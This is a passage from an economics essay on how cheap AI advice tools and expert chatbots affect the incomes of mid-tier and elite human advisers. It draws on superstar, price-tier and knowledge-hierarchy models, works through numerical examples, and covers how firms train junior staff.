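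The membership also covers Kennedy's other parenting material, so the revenue does not show how much the chatbot earns on its own. Some investors and sellers still treat Good Inside as a model. In *I was one of the internet's first influencers* (2026), David Bennahum cites it as proof that experts can now sell their knowledge without being limited by their available time. Bennahum has a commercial interest in this claim because he runs Onix, which builds similar AI systems.

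Other prices come mostly from a Wall Street Journal report of January 2026, which Gizmodo summarised. The dating coach Matthew Hussey charges $39 a month for "Matthew AI". Users have had over a million conversations with it, including 1.9 million minutes of speech. That is nearly 32,000 hours, or about 32 years of work for a coach who gives 1,000 hours of sessions a year. Most conversations were probably much shorter than a coaching session, since they averaged less than two minutes of speech, although the bot also takes text.

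The motivational speaker Tony Robbins sells a coaching bot for $99 a month. Bridget Regan of Steno.ai, which built the bot, says demand for Robbins's guidance is essentially unlimited and his time is the constraint. The app works in 23 languages, according to eWeek's *Tony Robbins Just Cloned Himself Into an AI App*. Business founders can also consult a chatbot version of the investor Mark Cuban through the teaching company MasterClass (Fortune, 2025). These reports don't give the number of paying users for either product, and nobody has shown that clients of these bots do better than people who ask a general chatbot.

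These examples clearly meet Rosen's second condition, since serving one more subscriber takes little more than some computing time. They are weaker evidence on the first. Koenig told the American Economic Association, for *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), that superstar effects do not arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one. The effects are also likely to be smaller where people can learn the skill, because then many sellers are close substitutes. Much mid-tier work is like this. A small company needs a correct tax return, and a more brilliant accountant adds almost nothing beyond that. In the invented market, all ten advisers would then have nearly the same quality, and none could charge much above cost.

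Fame may matter more than skill, because clients often cannot judge advice. Coachvox AI, which sells chatbot versions of coaches, tells its customers that demand for the bot depends directly on their personal brand. The economist Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars can emerge without any difference in talent, because people enjoy an artist more when others know the artist too. Parents who discuss Kennedy's advice with friends may benefit in the same way. An excellent but unknown therapist could build a chatbot and find no subscribers.

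### Experts who direct AI tools

Advisers can also reach more clients by directing AI tools rather than selling a copy of themselves. A senior consultant might use AI to research, draft and calculate, and take on twice as many projects while remaining responsible for each one. Epoch AI expects AI researchers with good judgement and long experience of managing others to gain most as research turns into supervising AI. In what economists call a knowledge hierarchy, experts handle only the work that others cannot.

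In the table's column for 20 clients per adviser, each adviser's capacity doubles while the number of clients stays the same, so only five of the ten advisers are still needed. The income of the adviser of quality 95 falls from $40 to zero. But if lower prices bring in another hundred clients with the same needs, all ten advisers are busy again. The best adviser then earns $180 and the adviser of quality 95 earns $80, twice as much as at the start. In this example, whether mid-tier advisers survive depends more on how many new clients arrive than on how good the top advisers are.

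### Tailoring, attention and local trust

Advice depends on facts about the client. An adviser may need to learn that a company's largest customer is about to leave, or that a child who "hates maths" has missed a year of fractions. An AI tool can question thousands of clients at once, so the need to tailor advice limits an adviser's reach less than it did when the only way to reach everyone was to broadcast the same advice. It is still a limit when clients do not know what to mention or do not want to type it, and some of an ordinary accountant's work is noticing such things.

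Clients who pay for a person's attention are harder to serve at scale. David Ghiyam, a spiritual teacher, offers a chatbot from $1 a month and charges $15,000 for a private hour. The difference shows that he does not consider the two services interchangeable, though the advertised price does not prove that many people pay it. Similarly, Lee Ji-young told an interviewer that when she lived in Seoul, parents stopped her for advice at every step of a walk and consulted her while she ran on a treadmill, even though their children could already watch her lectures.

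Rosen's theory could also account for hollowing out, because an expert's attention is limited. A famous expert can sell copies of their advice at the bottom of the market and a few hours of their time at the top, drawing clients away from mid-tier advisers. This would happen only if clients in the middle cared more about the expert's ideas than about regular attention from an adviser. A parent who wants a weekly conversation about a struggling child, for example, can't get it from a $25 subscription or from a star with no free hours.

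Local trust and licensing rules protect some advisers too. Clients choose an accountant on a neighbour's recommendation, and lawyers and therapists often need a licence where they practise. Early television shows that followed local events were similarly less popular elsewhere, which helps explain why few entertainers moved to cities with new stations. Koenig also found that live entertainment suffered less where it was immersive and unlike television. The closest parallel in advice would be work done in the client's office or home. Yet the local stars of early television lost their advantage once videotape made national filming practical, so a preference for local advisers may last only as long as the alternative is clearly worse.

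### When the seller is an AI company

A chatbot made from one expert competes with general chatbots that have learned from a vast range of published writing, often including the same expert's. eWeek notes that people were already asking ChatGPT for the sort of coaching that Robbins now sells. In a superstar market, the leader can charge only for what it offers beyond the next best seller. Kennedy's subscribers pay more than the $20 price of a standard ChatGPT plan, so they must see something extra in the advice, the other material or the name. Bennahum responds that experts hold valuable knowledge they have never put online. That would protect a clinician with thousands of unpublished case notes better than a speaker whose method is already in widely sold books.

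Suppose an AI company enters the invented market with a tool of quality 95 that can serve anyone at the same cost as a human, while each human adviser can again serve only ten clients. The five advisers below the best five now earn nothing above cost. The best adviser can charge only $5 more than the tool, so earnings above cost fall from $90 to $50. If the tool improves to quality 99, the best adviser earns $10 above cost and everyone else earns nothing above it. A cheaper tool has the same effect as a better one. In this version, the middle loses its clients, and the top also loses most of its premium unless the best advisers improve along with the tool or offer something it cannot.

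AI researchers may be the people in this market who most clearly meet Rosen's conditions. As Epoch AI points out, the same handful of models serves almost a billion ChatGPT users, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Star researchers at leading companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. Some of the money that clients used to pay mid-tier advisers would then go to these researchers and their employers rather than to a more famous adviser.

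## Cheap advice and the choice between price tiers

Unlike the clients in the superstar example, real clients put different values on a point of quality. A company facing a lawsuit that could close it will pay far more for a slightly better lawyer than a driver contesting a parking fine will, although both would choose the better lawyer if the two lawyers cost the same. Economists call this vertical differentiation, meaning that buyers agree on which product is better but differ in how much more they will pay for it. It explains how cheap, average and expensive advisers can all find clients.

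*Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) models a buyer of type $t$ who gains $tq - p$ from a product of quality $q$ at price $p$, where $t$ measures how much the buyer cares about quality. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) instead attributes differences in willingness to pay for quality to income, since the same fee is a smaller sacrifice for a richer buyer.

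### Three tiers at fixed prices

In a hypothetical market, clients' types are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A mid-tier human adviser offers quality 0.6 for a price of 0.24, and a top adviser offers quality 1.0 for 0.56. Going without advice costs nothing and has no value.

A client prefers the mid-tier adviser to no adviser if $0.6t > 0.24$, which means their type $t$ is above 0.4. They prefer the top adviser to the mid-tier one if $t - 0.56 > 0.6t - 0.24$, which means $t$ is above 0.8. So 40% of clients hire nobody, 40% hire the mid-tier adviser and 20% hire the top one. The boundary between any two neighbouring tiers is the gap in price divided by the gap in quality.

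An AI tool now enters at a price of 0.03, and the human advisers leave their prices unchanged. The table shows each option's share of all potential clients, rounded to the nearest percentage point.

| Situation | No advice | AI tool | Mid-tier human | Top human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | – | 40% | 20% |
| AI quality 0.30 | 10% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| AI quality 0.35 | 9% | 73% | 0% | 18% |
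| AI quality 0.45 | 7% | 90% | 0% | 4% |
| AI quality 0.30, mid-tier human lifted to 0.8 | 10% | 32% | 58% | 0% |

At quality 0.30, the tool is half as good as the mid-tier adviser for an eighth of the price. The boundary between them is the price gap divided by the quality gap, 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.7, so the mid-tier adviser keeps only the client types from 0.7 to 0.8. At quality 0.35, the boundary moves to 0.84, past the point where clients prefer the top adviser. The mid-tier adviser loses its last client when the tool's quality reaches about 0.34, still little more than half its own.

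The top adviser is safe only while the tool's quality is low. A client of type 0.9 gains 0.30 from the mid-tier adviser, so the top adviser, worth 0.90 to this client, can charge up to 0.60. A tool of quality 0.45 is worth 0.375 to the same client after subtracting its price. The most the top adviser can charge then falls to 0.525, and the client leaves. McGurk and Khachaturov similarly describe cheap machine output as a new benchmark against which people must justify their fees.

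In the last row, the mid-tier adviser uses AI to reach quality 0.8 at the same price. The top adviser now offers only 0.2 more quality for 0.32 more money, which isn't worth it even to the client who values quality most. This outcome depends on AI helping weaker advisers more than stronger ones. If AI raised the top adviser's quality by the same amount, to 1.2, the top adviser would keep its 20% share and the mid-tier adviser would have 38%.

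At AI quality 0.30, as in the earlier market of 1,000 clients, the middle has hollowed out when measured by revenue but not by number of clients, because the top adviser gains no clients. Half of the tool's users had no adviser before.

All of this assumes that clients rank human advisers above the tool. If they thought the tool was as good as a mid-tier adviser, the adviser would have to match its price. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this ranking in a market for simple computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals each designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, while another AI gave the same agent a single set of instructions with no human help. Buyers in the first study offered an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateurs'. Professionals did better than the amateurs but worse than the AI. Telling buyers who had designed a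 game made no detectable difference to what they would pay.

The designers had expected to win, by 9 cents on average among the amateurs and 17 cents among the professionals. They had an AI tool too, so the experiment is a reason not to assume that a human with AI necessarily beats the AI alone. But a buyer can judge a game by playing it for a minute and loses almost nothing if it is dull. Advice is harder for clients to judge, and the human's reputation or legal responsibility may matter more to them.

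### When advisers change their prices

An adviser who loses three-quarters of their clients will probably change their price. Suppose that serving a client costs the mid-tier adviser 0.144 and the top adviser 0.48. At these costs, each adviser's starting price (0.24 for the mid-tier, 0.56 for the top) is the most profitable one given the other's price. The table shows where prices settle once the AI tool arrives, again priced at 0.03.

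| AI quality | Mid-tier price | Top price | AI's share | Middle's share | Top's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.24 | 0.56 | – | 40% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 45% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 53% | 26% | 13% |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 76% | 9% | 9% |

The middle tier now survives in every case. At quality 0.30 it loses a quarter of its clients instead of three-quarters, but its profit falls by about 59%. At quality 0.45 its price is barely above cost, and an adviser who had to pay office rent would close. When the tool is poor, the top tier does worse than it did with fixed prices because the cheaper middle tier takes some of its clients.

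To regain a 40% share, the mid-tier adviser would have to cut its price to about 0.175, some 27% below its starting price. It would choose that price only if the cost of serving a client fell to about 0.106. So AI can restore the mid-tier share if it cuts the adviser's costs by about a quarter, for example by shortening the time each case takes. Even then, the adviser's profit would be almost 30% lower than before AI.

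If AI raises the mid-tier adviser's quality to 0.8 instead, the adviser can charge more. The best price is 0.28, just low enough that the top adviser cannot profitably attract any clients, and the mid-tier adviser serves half the market. This assumes a single mid-tier seller. If many mid-tier advisers had the same tool and sold identical advice, competition would drive their price down to 0.144. They would then serve 77% of potential clients, who would keep nearly all the benefit.

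Competition between products of similar quality is central to Shaked and Sutton's argument. They assume that production costs nothing and that buyers' incomes are evenly spread. If the highest income is between two and four times the lowest, exactly two qualities survive, however many firms enter. Competition between the better products pushes their prices so low that even the poorest buyer would not take a worse one for free. Two firms with the same quality earn nothing, so they choose different qualities. Both then earn more as the better product improves.

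The best human advisers have costs that stop them from cutting prices until everyone can afford them. The result is therefore more relevant to AI tools, which cost little to run, and is a reason to doubt that many tiers of chatbot will last. It also gives mid-tier advisers a reason to move away from the tool's level of quality, upwards if they can.

The tool's quality may depend on who sells it. Mussa and Rosen studied a single seller of both cheap and expensive versions and found that it holds down the quality of the cheap one. Making the cheap version slightly worse costs the seller little revenue from the people who buy it and lets the seller charge more for the expensive version. Unlike an AI company that sells no human advice, an elite firm with its own chatbot would have this incentive, because a client who finds the bot adequate may stop paying for a partner.

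*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a market in which advisers have much less room to charge for quality. Service firms compete with anyone who resells the output of a generic AI model, and buyers look only for the lowest price per unit of quality. A firm whose work is twice as good can therefore charge at most twice the generic price. The mid-tier adviser of quality 0.6 could charge only 0.06, twice the price of a tool of quality 0.30 and far below the adviser's cost. The rule fits work that clients can buy in larger or smaller amounts, such as routine research, but not a custody dispute, where, as with Rosen's singers, quantity cannot replace quality.

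Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, predict that sellers' choices will create a "middle-class hollow" in creative content. In their model, each creator either works unaided, at a cost that rises with the square of quality, or uses AI cheaply up to a quality ceiling. Creators whose unaided work would be only slightly better than the ceiling earn more by using AI, which leaves a gap just above the ceiling. They also simulate 50 human creators competing with three AI models. They tuned the simulation so that some humans survive and others do not, so the survival of a few at the top is no evidence that the same will happen in a real market.

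### Why a top adviser might charge more

In these examples, competition from AI lowers the top adviser's price, but evidence from medicines suggests that the price can also rise. When a drug loses its patent, other manufacturers sell generic copies, usually much more cheaply. In *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (1997), Frank and Salkever studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the early to mid-1980s. Generic prices fell sharply, while brand-name prices rose. The usual explanation is that price-sensitive buyers had switched to the generics, so the remaining brand-name buyers were less sensitive to price.

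Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, apply this reasoning to expensive law firms. An expensive firm has two kinds of work. Loyal clients hardly react to its price, and flexible ones readily move to a cheaper firm. Without AI of its own, the firm earns most by charging

$$p - m = \frac{D_B + D_F}{\lambda_B D_B + \lambda_F D_F}$$

where $p$ is its price, $m$ its cost, $D_B$ and $D_F$ the amounts of loyal and flexible work it keeps, and $\lambda_B$ and $\lambda_F$ the proportion of each that it loses when the price rises by one unit.

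Suppose a firm's cost is $100 an hour, and each extra dollar on its fee drives away 0.2% of the hours bought by loyal clients and 1% of those bought by flexible clients. With only loyal clients, the firm would charge $600, the fee at which the income from adding another dollar to every remaining hour equals the profit lost on the hours driven away. With only flexible clients, it would charge $200. Because it has to charge everyone the same, its best fee is between the two. If loyal and flexible clients each buy half of its 100 hours, an extra dollar drives away 0.6% of its hours on average, and the best fee is $267.

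A cheaper rival then adopts AI, and flexible clients value the improvement at about $50 an hour. Many of them leave, so the firm gives them less weight when it sets one fee for both groups. Its new best fee is $378, at which it sells 40 hours to loyal clients and 10 to flexible ones. It charges 42% more, works half as many hours and earns 17% less profit. Clients who stay pay more for the same work, and the firm's rising fee is a sign that its competitive position has weakened.

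This numerical example illustrates Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues, in which a better offer from the challenger raises the premium firm's price and reduces its volume of work. They say the result holds only if flexible clients are more sensitive to price than loyal ones, the challenger's fee stays fixed, and the premium firm doesn't change its own use of AI. If the premium firm also adopts AI, its costs on flexible work fall, which pulls its price back down.

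The result also depends on how clients' willingness to pay varies within each group. Zhang and colleagues assume that a given price rise always drives away the same percentage of a group, so a rival's improvement removes some flexible clients without making the rest more sensitive to price. In the market with types from 0 to 1, the top adviser's price fell because willingness to pay has a firm upper limit, and the fewer clients the adviser has, the larger the proportion that leaves when the price goes up. The two models differ on whether top advisers have a core of clients who give little thought to price.

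Large legal matters might supply such a core. In the model, clients forbid the use of AI when a lot is at stake, because the possible loss from an error or a leak then outweighs the convenience. The same clients would pay the most for an elite lawyer. Law firms' clients do restrict AI in this way, but Zhang and colleagues say the link between restrictions and willingness to pay still needs testing.

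An adviser's average fee can also rise without any client paying more. A firm that bills 50 hours of lawsuits at $900 and 50 hours of contracts at $500 averages $700 an hour. If it loses 40 hours of contract work, its average rises to $833. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest American law firms grew much faster than hours in 2025. That could reflect either a similar change in the mix of work or higher fees for the same work.

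More recent drug prices do not follow the selection pattern. Saha and Xu (2021), in *The 'Generic Competition Paradox' Revisited*, followed 78 branded products from 2009 to 2020. Relative to prescription prices in general, brand prices rose 6.0% a year before generics arrived and fell 1.3% a year afterwards. These are list prices, which leave out rebates. Saha and Xu think the market had changed since the 1980s. Insurers had begun to charge patients less for generics, most states required pharmacists to substitute them unless the doctor objected, and three purchasing managers had come to account for 90% of buying.

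The change matters for advice because only some clients have professional buyers. A large company's legal or purchasing department can compare bids and send routine work elsewhere, much as an insurer does. A parent who trusts a particular tutor probably does neither. Judging by the drug evidence, after cheap competition arrives, fees are more likely to rise where loyal individuals pay their own bills than where a department does the buying.

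### People who had no adviser before

Zhang and colleagues also model people who would otherwise get no help. Someone with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, do the work alone or drop the matter. A lawyer wins more often but charges a fee. Doing it alone takes time and effort, mainly to draft documents, and AI reduces that effort.

For example, a lawyer charges $4,000 and wins 80% of cases. People who represent themselves win 40%, and the drafting is as much of a burden to them as paying $1,800. On average, people do best by dropping claims worth less than $4,500, representing themselves for claims between $4,500 and $5,500, and hiring the lawyer for larger ones. If AI cuts the burden to $600, self-representation becomes the best choice for claims between $1,500 and $8,500. The lawyer loses the business from claims between $5,500 and $8,500, while claims between $1,500 and $4,500 are new, because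 their owners would otherwise have dropped them.

If claims of every size were equally common, half of the increase in self-representation would be new activity. Small claims are probably more common than large ones, which would make the new share larger. Zhang and colleagues find self-representation rising in American federal courts while household spending on lawyers has held up. A rise in the number of people using AI for advice is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how many have left a human adviser.

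New users of AI tools do not by themselves restore demand for mid-tier advisers. In the market with an AI tool of quality 0.30, the newcomers have types from 0.1 to 0.4. Even those at 0.4 gain 0.09 from the tool, so they would hire the mid-tier adviser only at a price of 0.15 or less, barely above the adviser's cost. More newcomers would hire a human only if their situation changed. For example, a shop owner might learn from a chatbot that a letter from the tax office is more serious than it looked, or a student might get far enough with a cheap tool to try for a better university.

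Such people move up the scale of types because advice is now worth more to them. If a third of the newcomers did so and hired the mid-tier adviser at the old price, the middle's share would double from 10% to 20%, still only half its old level. Every newcomer would have to hire a human to restore the old share at that price. Lower costs are therefore a more plausible way to restore it than chatbot referrals, although the two could work together.

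### What each outcome would look like in data

| Outcome | Clients and hours | Fee for the same piece of work |
|---|---|---|
| The middle vanishes and the top holds | Mid-tier advisers lose clients to tools; top advisers keep theirs | Falls in the middle before firms close; roughly steady at the top |
| The top follows the middle | Both lose clients to tools | Falls in both tiers |
| The middle wins | Mid-tier advisers gain clients from the top and from people who had no adviser | Steady or higher in the middle if few rivals can match the improvement; lower if many can |
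| Selection at the top | Top advisers lose routine work and keep clients who are less sensitive to price | Rises at the top |
| Mostly new demand | Use of tools grows quickly; human advisers' client numbers hardly change | Little change |

The third column is the hardest to fill in. Most published figures are averages over all the work a firm sold, so an increase could reflect higher fees or a change in the kind of work. Tracking the price of a fixed task, such as a simple will or an hour with the same tutor, avoids this. Following clients rather than sellers also helps, since only clients who used a tool can report whether they would otherwise have hired an accountant or gone without advice.

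The results of a survey would also depend on when it was taken. In the example, with prices fixed, a tool of quality 0.30 draws clients away from mid-tier advisers, while elite advisers keep all of theirs and take a larger share of revenue. After a few improvements raise the tool's quality to 0.45, elite advisers have lost most of their clients.

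## Knowledge hierarchies: which advisers AI replaces and which it assists

The pricing models treat each adviser as a single seller with a fixed quality, but most advisory firms are teams of juniors and seniors. The effect on a mid-tier adviser depends on whether AI can independently do the junior's job, the senior's job or neither.

### Routine problems and exceptions

The economist Luis Garicano gave the standard account of such teams in 2000. In his model, every project contains a problem of unknown difficulty. A worker tries to solve it first and, if that fails, passes it to a solver, who knows more and works only on problems that others could not solve. This arrangement, called a knowledge hierarchy, saves the solver's time for the problems that need it.

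Let $z$ be the share of problems a worker can solve alone, and $h$ the share of the solver's working time that one question takes up. If each worker handles one project per period, the number of workers a solver can support is

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

With $h = 0.5$, a solver can support five workers who each solve 60% of their problems, or ten who each solve 80%. Good juniors therefore let a partner run a bigger team, and a good partner raises the output of the whole team, so the best seniors tend to hire the best juniors.

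Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that working in hierarchies raised American lawyers' output by at least 30% and raised the earnings of a lawyer at the 95th percentile from 3.7 to 4.8 times those of the median lawyer. They describe the effect as substantial but not dramatic, because clients' legal problems are diverse and the solutions are usually customized.

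### Adding AI to the team

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this model. Every AI agent has the same knowledge, $z_{AI}$, and any firm can rent agents by paying for computing power. Autonomous agents can take on projects or answer questions, while co-pilots can only answer questions. There are more agents than people can work with, so some autonomous agents work alone, and the rent for an agent settles at what it produces alone, which is $z_{AI}$. A person who knows as much as the AI can earn no more than that, and is always worse off than before AI.

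Their illustrations use $h = 0.5$ and people whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Before AI, the top 24% are solvers and everyone else is a worker. Solving the equations for this case gives the earnings in the table, where a solved problem is worth 1.

| Person's knowledge | Before AI | Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.425 | Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.85 | Co-pilot AI, knowledge 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
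| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

A partner in a mid-tier firm fits best at about 0.8, just above the line between workers and solvers, and an elite partner is close to 1.

When autonomous AI has the same knowledge as an ordinary worker (0.425), it supplies cheap routine labour, and firms want more solvers to direct it. The better human workers are promoted, so everyone with knowledge above about 0.53 becomes a solver. The best solvers switch from leading people to leading AI agents. The remaining workers have to take their questions to weaker, newly promoted solvers, and the least knowledgeable lose a quarter of their pay. Everyone above about 0.61 gains, including the mid-tier partner, whose earnings rise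 by almost half.

When autonomous AI knows as much as a good solver (0.85), the movement reverses, and human solvers between 0.76 and 0.85 go back to routine work because firms can rent equally good advice from AI. The bottom third of people ask AI for help and earn more. The top 5% also earn more, since they direct AI workers that rarely need their help. Everyone between about 0.63 and 0.95 earns less. The mid-tier partner becomes a worker again and earns 8% less, and someone who knows exactly as much as the AI earns 15% less. This case most resembles a hollow middle, although the gap is in earnings and the model has no clients or price tiers.

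The most knowledgeable person earns 2.00 in both cases with autonomous AI, because they have time to answer two questions per period and each answer rescues a project worth 1. Their time is scarce and AI labour is plentiful, so the gains from autonomous AI go mainly to the most knowledgeable people.

If the AI with knowledge of 0.85 can only answer questions, every project still needs a person. Some computing power sits idle, so its price falls to zero and people who use the AI keep the full value of their work. The bottom 73% all use it and earn 0.85 each. The top earner's earnings fall by about a fifth. The mid-tier partner's earnings hardly change, but a complete beginner now earns nearly as much as the partner. A weaker co-pilot, with knowledge of 0.425, would change much less, since only the bottom tenth would use it.

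Total output is nevertheless higher with autonomous AI, because agents that would otherwise be idle take on projects. With three agents per person, autonomous AI with a knowledge level of 0.85 raises output to about 3.3 per person, compared with 0.87 for the co-pilot. But 2.55 of the 3.3 goes to the owners of the computing power, and people earn less on average than with the co-pilot.

These results also depend on questions being fairly quick to ask. In the same example, if one question takes more than three-quarters of a solver's time, some people do better working alone, as many therapists and tutors do. Explaining a patient's history to a colleague could easily take that long. In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs found that autonomous AI can harm even the most knowledgeable people when questions take this long.

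### Garicano's four scenarios

In September 2025, Garicano, in *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025), arranged these possibilities into four scenarios.

| | AI with basic knowledge | AI with expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Superstars and displacement: top experts direct cheap AI labour, and entry-level jobs vanish | Dystopia: AI replaces experts as well as juniors |
| Co-pilot | Novice augmentation: beginners improve a lot and experts only a little | Great compression: beginners get close to experts, and experience loses much of its value |

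He thought generative AI was then "largely Low-Level AI", good at routine thinking but lacking an expert's judgement. He saw both scenarios in the basic column happening at once, with a strong trend towards automation in the wider job market.

Two months later, in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Garicano revised the expert column. Dystopia now required computing power so plentiful that it cost nothing. As long as there are more worthwhile problems than computing power can tackle, he expected expert-level autonomous AI to work in teams with people, much like a co-pilot.

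AI has improved a good deal since he made that judgement. In January 2026 the best agent in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of long assignments in consulting, investment banking and corporate law, completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt. Professionals from firms such as McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and Skadden wrote the tasks (Mercor, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*). By September, models had advanced enough for Mercor to rework the test, which no longer rewards noncommittal answers (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026). The 24% score is a historical baseline and a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

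Whether those agents count as basic or expert depends on who already does the work, because Ide and Talamàs define the two levels relative to those people. So the same AI can be basic in a rich economy and expert in a poorer one, and this is probably true between firms too. An agent that can do an associate's work gives an elite partner cheap labour, but to a small consultancy that sells such work to local companies, it is a competitor as good as the owner. The agents of late 2026 are therefore probably expert at much of the standard written work that mid-tier advisers sell, and basic at the problems that reach elite partners. If so, mid-tier advisers face something like the table's fourth column while elite firms get the third, which is worse for the mid-tier than either column alone.

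The agents' autonomy depends on rules as well as ability. Garicano, in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), uses radiology as an example. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, and within a year an AI model outperformed radiologists on some tests. Demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs, partly because a person is still legally responsible for each patient. For the same reason, advice that only licensed people may legally give is closer to the co-pilot row. Consultants and coaches, who usually need no licence, have less protection.

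### Testing the assumptions

Ide and Talamàs assume that all firms use the same AI, because computing power can switch to whichever model performs best. In an extension with several models, a weaker one stays in use only if it needs much less computing power. Elite firms, though, can add private knowledge that their rivals cannot rent. McKinsey's internal tool, Lilli, draws on the firm's own knowledge and answers half a million queries a month, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Garicano. If such knowledge makes a real difference, elite firms get better AI than mid-tier firms. But if general models turn out to be just as good, mid-tier firms can subscribe to something close to what McKinsey spent years building.

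The basic version of the model assumes there are more projects worth attempting than computing power can handle, so nobody is unemployed. Ide and Talamàs also consider the opposite case, in which computing power exceeds the supply of projects. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and those who know more handle the problems it cannot solve. With an AI of knowledge 0.85, the mid-tier partner at 0.8 would be out of work.

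Garicano argues that this need not happen, since people can create new projects. He defines $C$ as the cost of turning a messy need into a task that an AI can attempt and someone can check. If $C$ is below $z_{AI}$, firms create tasks until computing power is scarce again and an agent rents for $z_{AI} - C$. For an AI of knowledge 0.85, a cost of 0.25 leaves a rent of 0.60. At a cost of 0.90, nobody creates new tasks, and the AI fills the existing ones. Humans therefore become redundant only if AI is autonomous, computing power exceeds what the available projects can use, and new projects are expensive to define.

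Demand for advice probably responds to price more in some markets than in others. A company files its annual accounts once a year however cheap accountants become, but families could buy much more tutoring if the price fell. Mid-tier advisers who rely on compliance work are therefore more exposed to a glut of computing power than those whose clients would buy more help if they could afford it.

In the model, an AI worker that cannot solve a problem passes it on, but real AI systems often give a wrong answer that looks right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adapts the hierarchy so that only someone who knows the subject can spot such errors. In this version, if AI does the workers' tasks, a firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because they have to check its output. If AI only assists the workers, or supports the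 experts, the firm can hire less knowledgeable juniors than before.

Checking also limits how much work one expert can direct. In the first example, a solver could support ten workers who solve 80% of their problems. If the solver must also spend 10% of a period checking each worker's output, they can support only five. If the AI never needed help, the original formula would set no limit on the number of agents per solver, but with checking the limit would be ten. Xu and colleagues find that the number of workers per expert first shrinks and then grows as AI improves, so firms may need as many senior people as before, or more, for some time.

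This gives competent mid-tier advisers something to sell, since many of them can recognise a bad contract clause or an implausible forecast. But clients who cannot judge advice also cannot tell whether anyone checked it. In William Blair's July 2026 podcast *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, Garicano described the temptation to skip the checking. Someone who gets an analysis in half an hour instead of twenty hours may decide that it is 80% right and hand it over, because finding the remaining errors would take almost as long as doing the work from scratch.

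In the same interview, he was sceptical of forecasts of mass unemployment. His book *Messy Jobs*, with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, treats most jobs as bundles of tasks that lose value when separated. When AI agents work under a star adviser, the gap between the star and everyone else widens, as in Rosen's superstar markets. When AI supplies the expertise and a person supplies the rest, as with the nurses in Autor and Thompson's example, less skilled people catch up. In his view, the professions that will do best combine a strong bundle of tasks with barriers to entry and demand that grows when prices fall. Ordinary therapists seem to meet all three conditions, but small consultancies have few barriers to entry.

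### How juniors pay for their training

A hierarchy also trains its own future solvers. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the trained employee. Professional firms get round this by training junior staff in exchange for their work. In his essay on the subject, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that charges clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The fees cover the associate's salary and leave something for the firm, and the associate accepts dull work and relatively low pay in return for learning the trade. Once software can review the contracts, trainees have much less to offer in exchange for their training.

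Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain. AI lowers the value of beginners' work, but it can also raise the value of a fully trained person who uses it. What matters is the ratio of the second to the first, or more exactly

$$R = \frac{\text{value of a trained expert with AI}}{\text{value of AI working alone}}$$

If $R$ is above $e$, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. Suppose a trained lawyer with AI produces $500,000 of work a year and AI alone produces $100,000. Then $R$ is 5, and the firm has good reason to keep training people. If AI improves until it produces $250,000 alone and $600,000 with the lawyer, the lawyer produces more than before, but $R$ falls to 2.4, which is below $e$.

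A simplified calculation shows why the threshold is $e$. An unpaid trainee could leave at any time and earn a living with the skills acquired so far. To keep the trainee until the end of year $T$, the senior must let the trainee's output grow at the interest rate $r$ until it reaches an expert's level, $X$. The value to the senior, in today's money, of all the work done along the way is

$$X\,T\,e^{-rT}$$

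which is greatest when $T = 1/r$. At an interest rate of 20%, that means five years. The trainee then starts at an output of $X/e$, or 37% of an expert's. If AI alone produces less than this, the trainee is useful from the first day. If it produces more, the early years of training bring the senior nothing.

Training continues when the ratio is below 2.72, but it gets shorter because the senior has less knowledge left to sell. Further improvements in AI could end it altogether. A later version of the paper, *Training in the Age of AI*, replaces the denominator of the ratio with the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. Firms would find either version hard to measure precisely.

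Mid-tier firms probably have lower ratios than elite ones because they mainly sell standard work, where an expert adds less to what AI can do alone. For example, a firm that trains people for unusual lawsuits may stay well above 2.72, while one that trains them for house purchases may fall below it.

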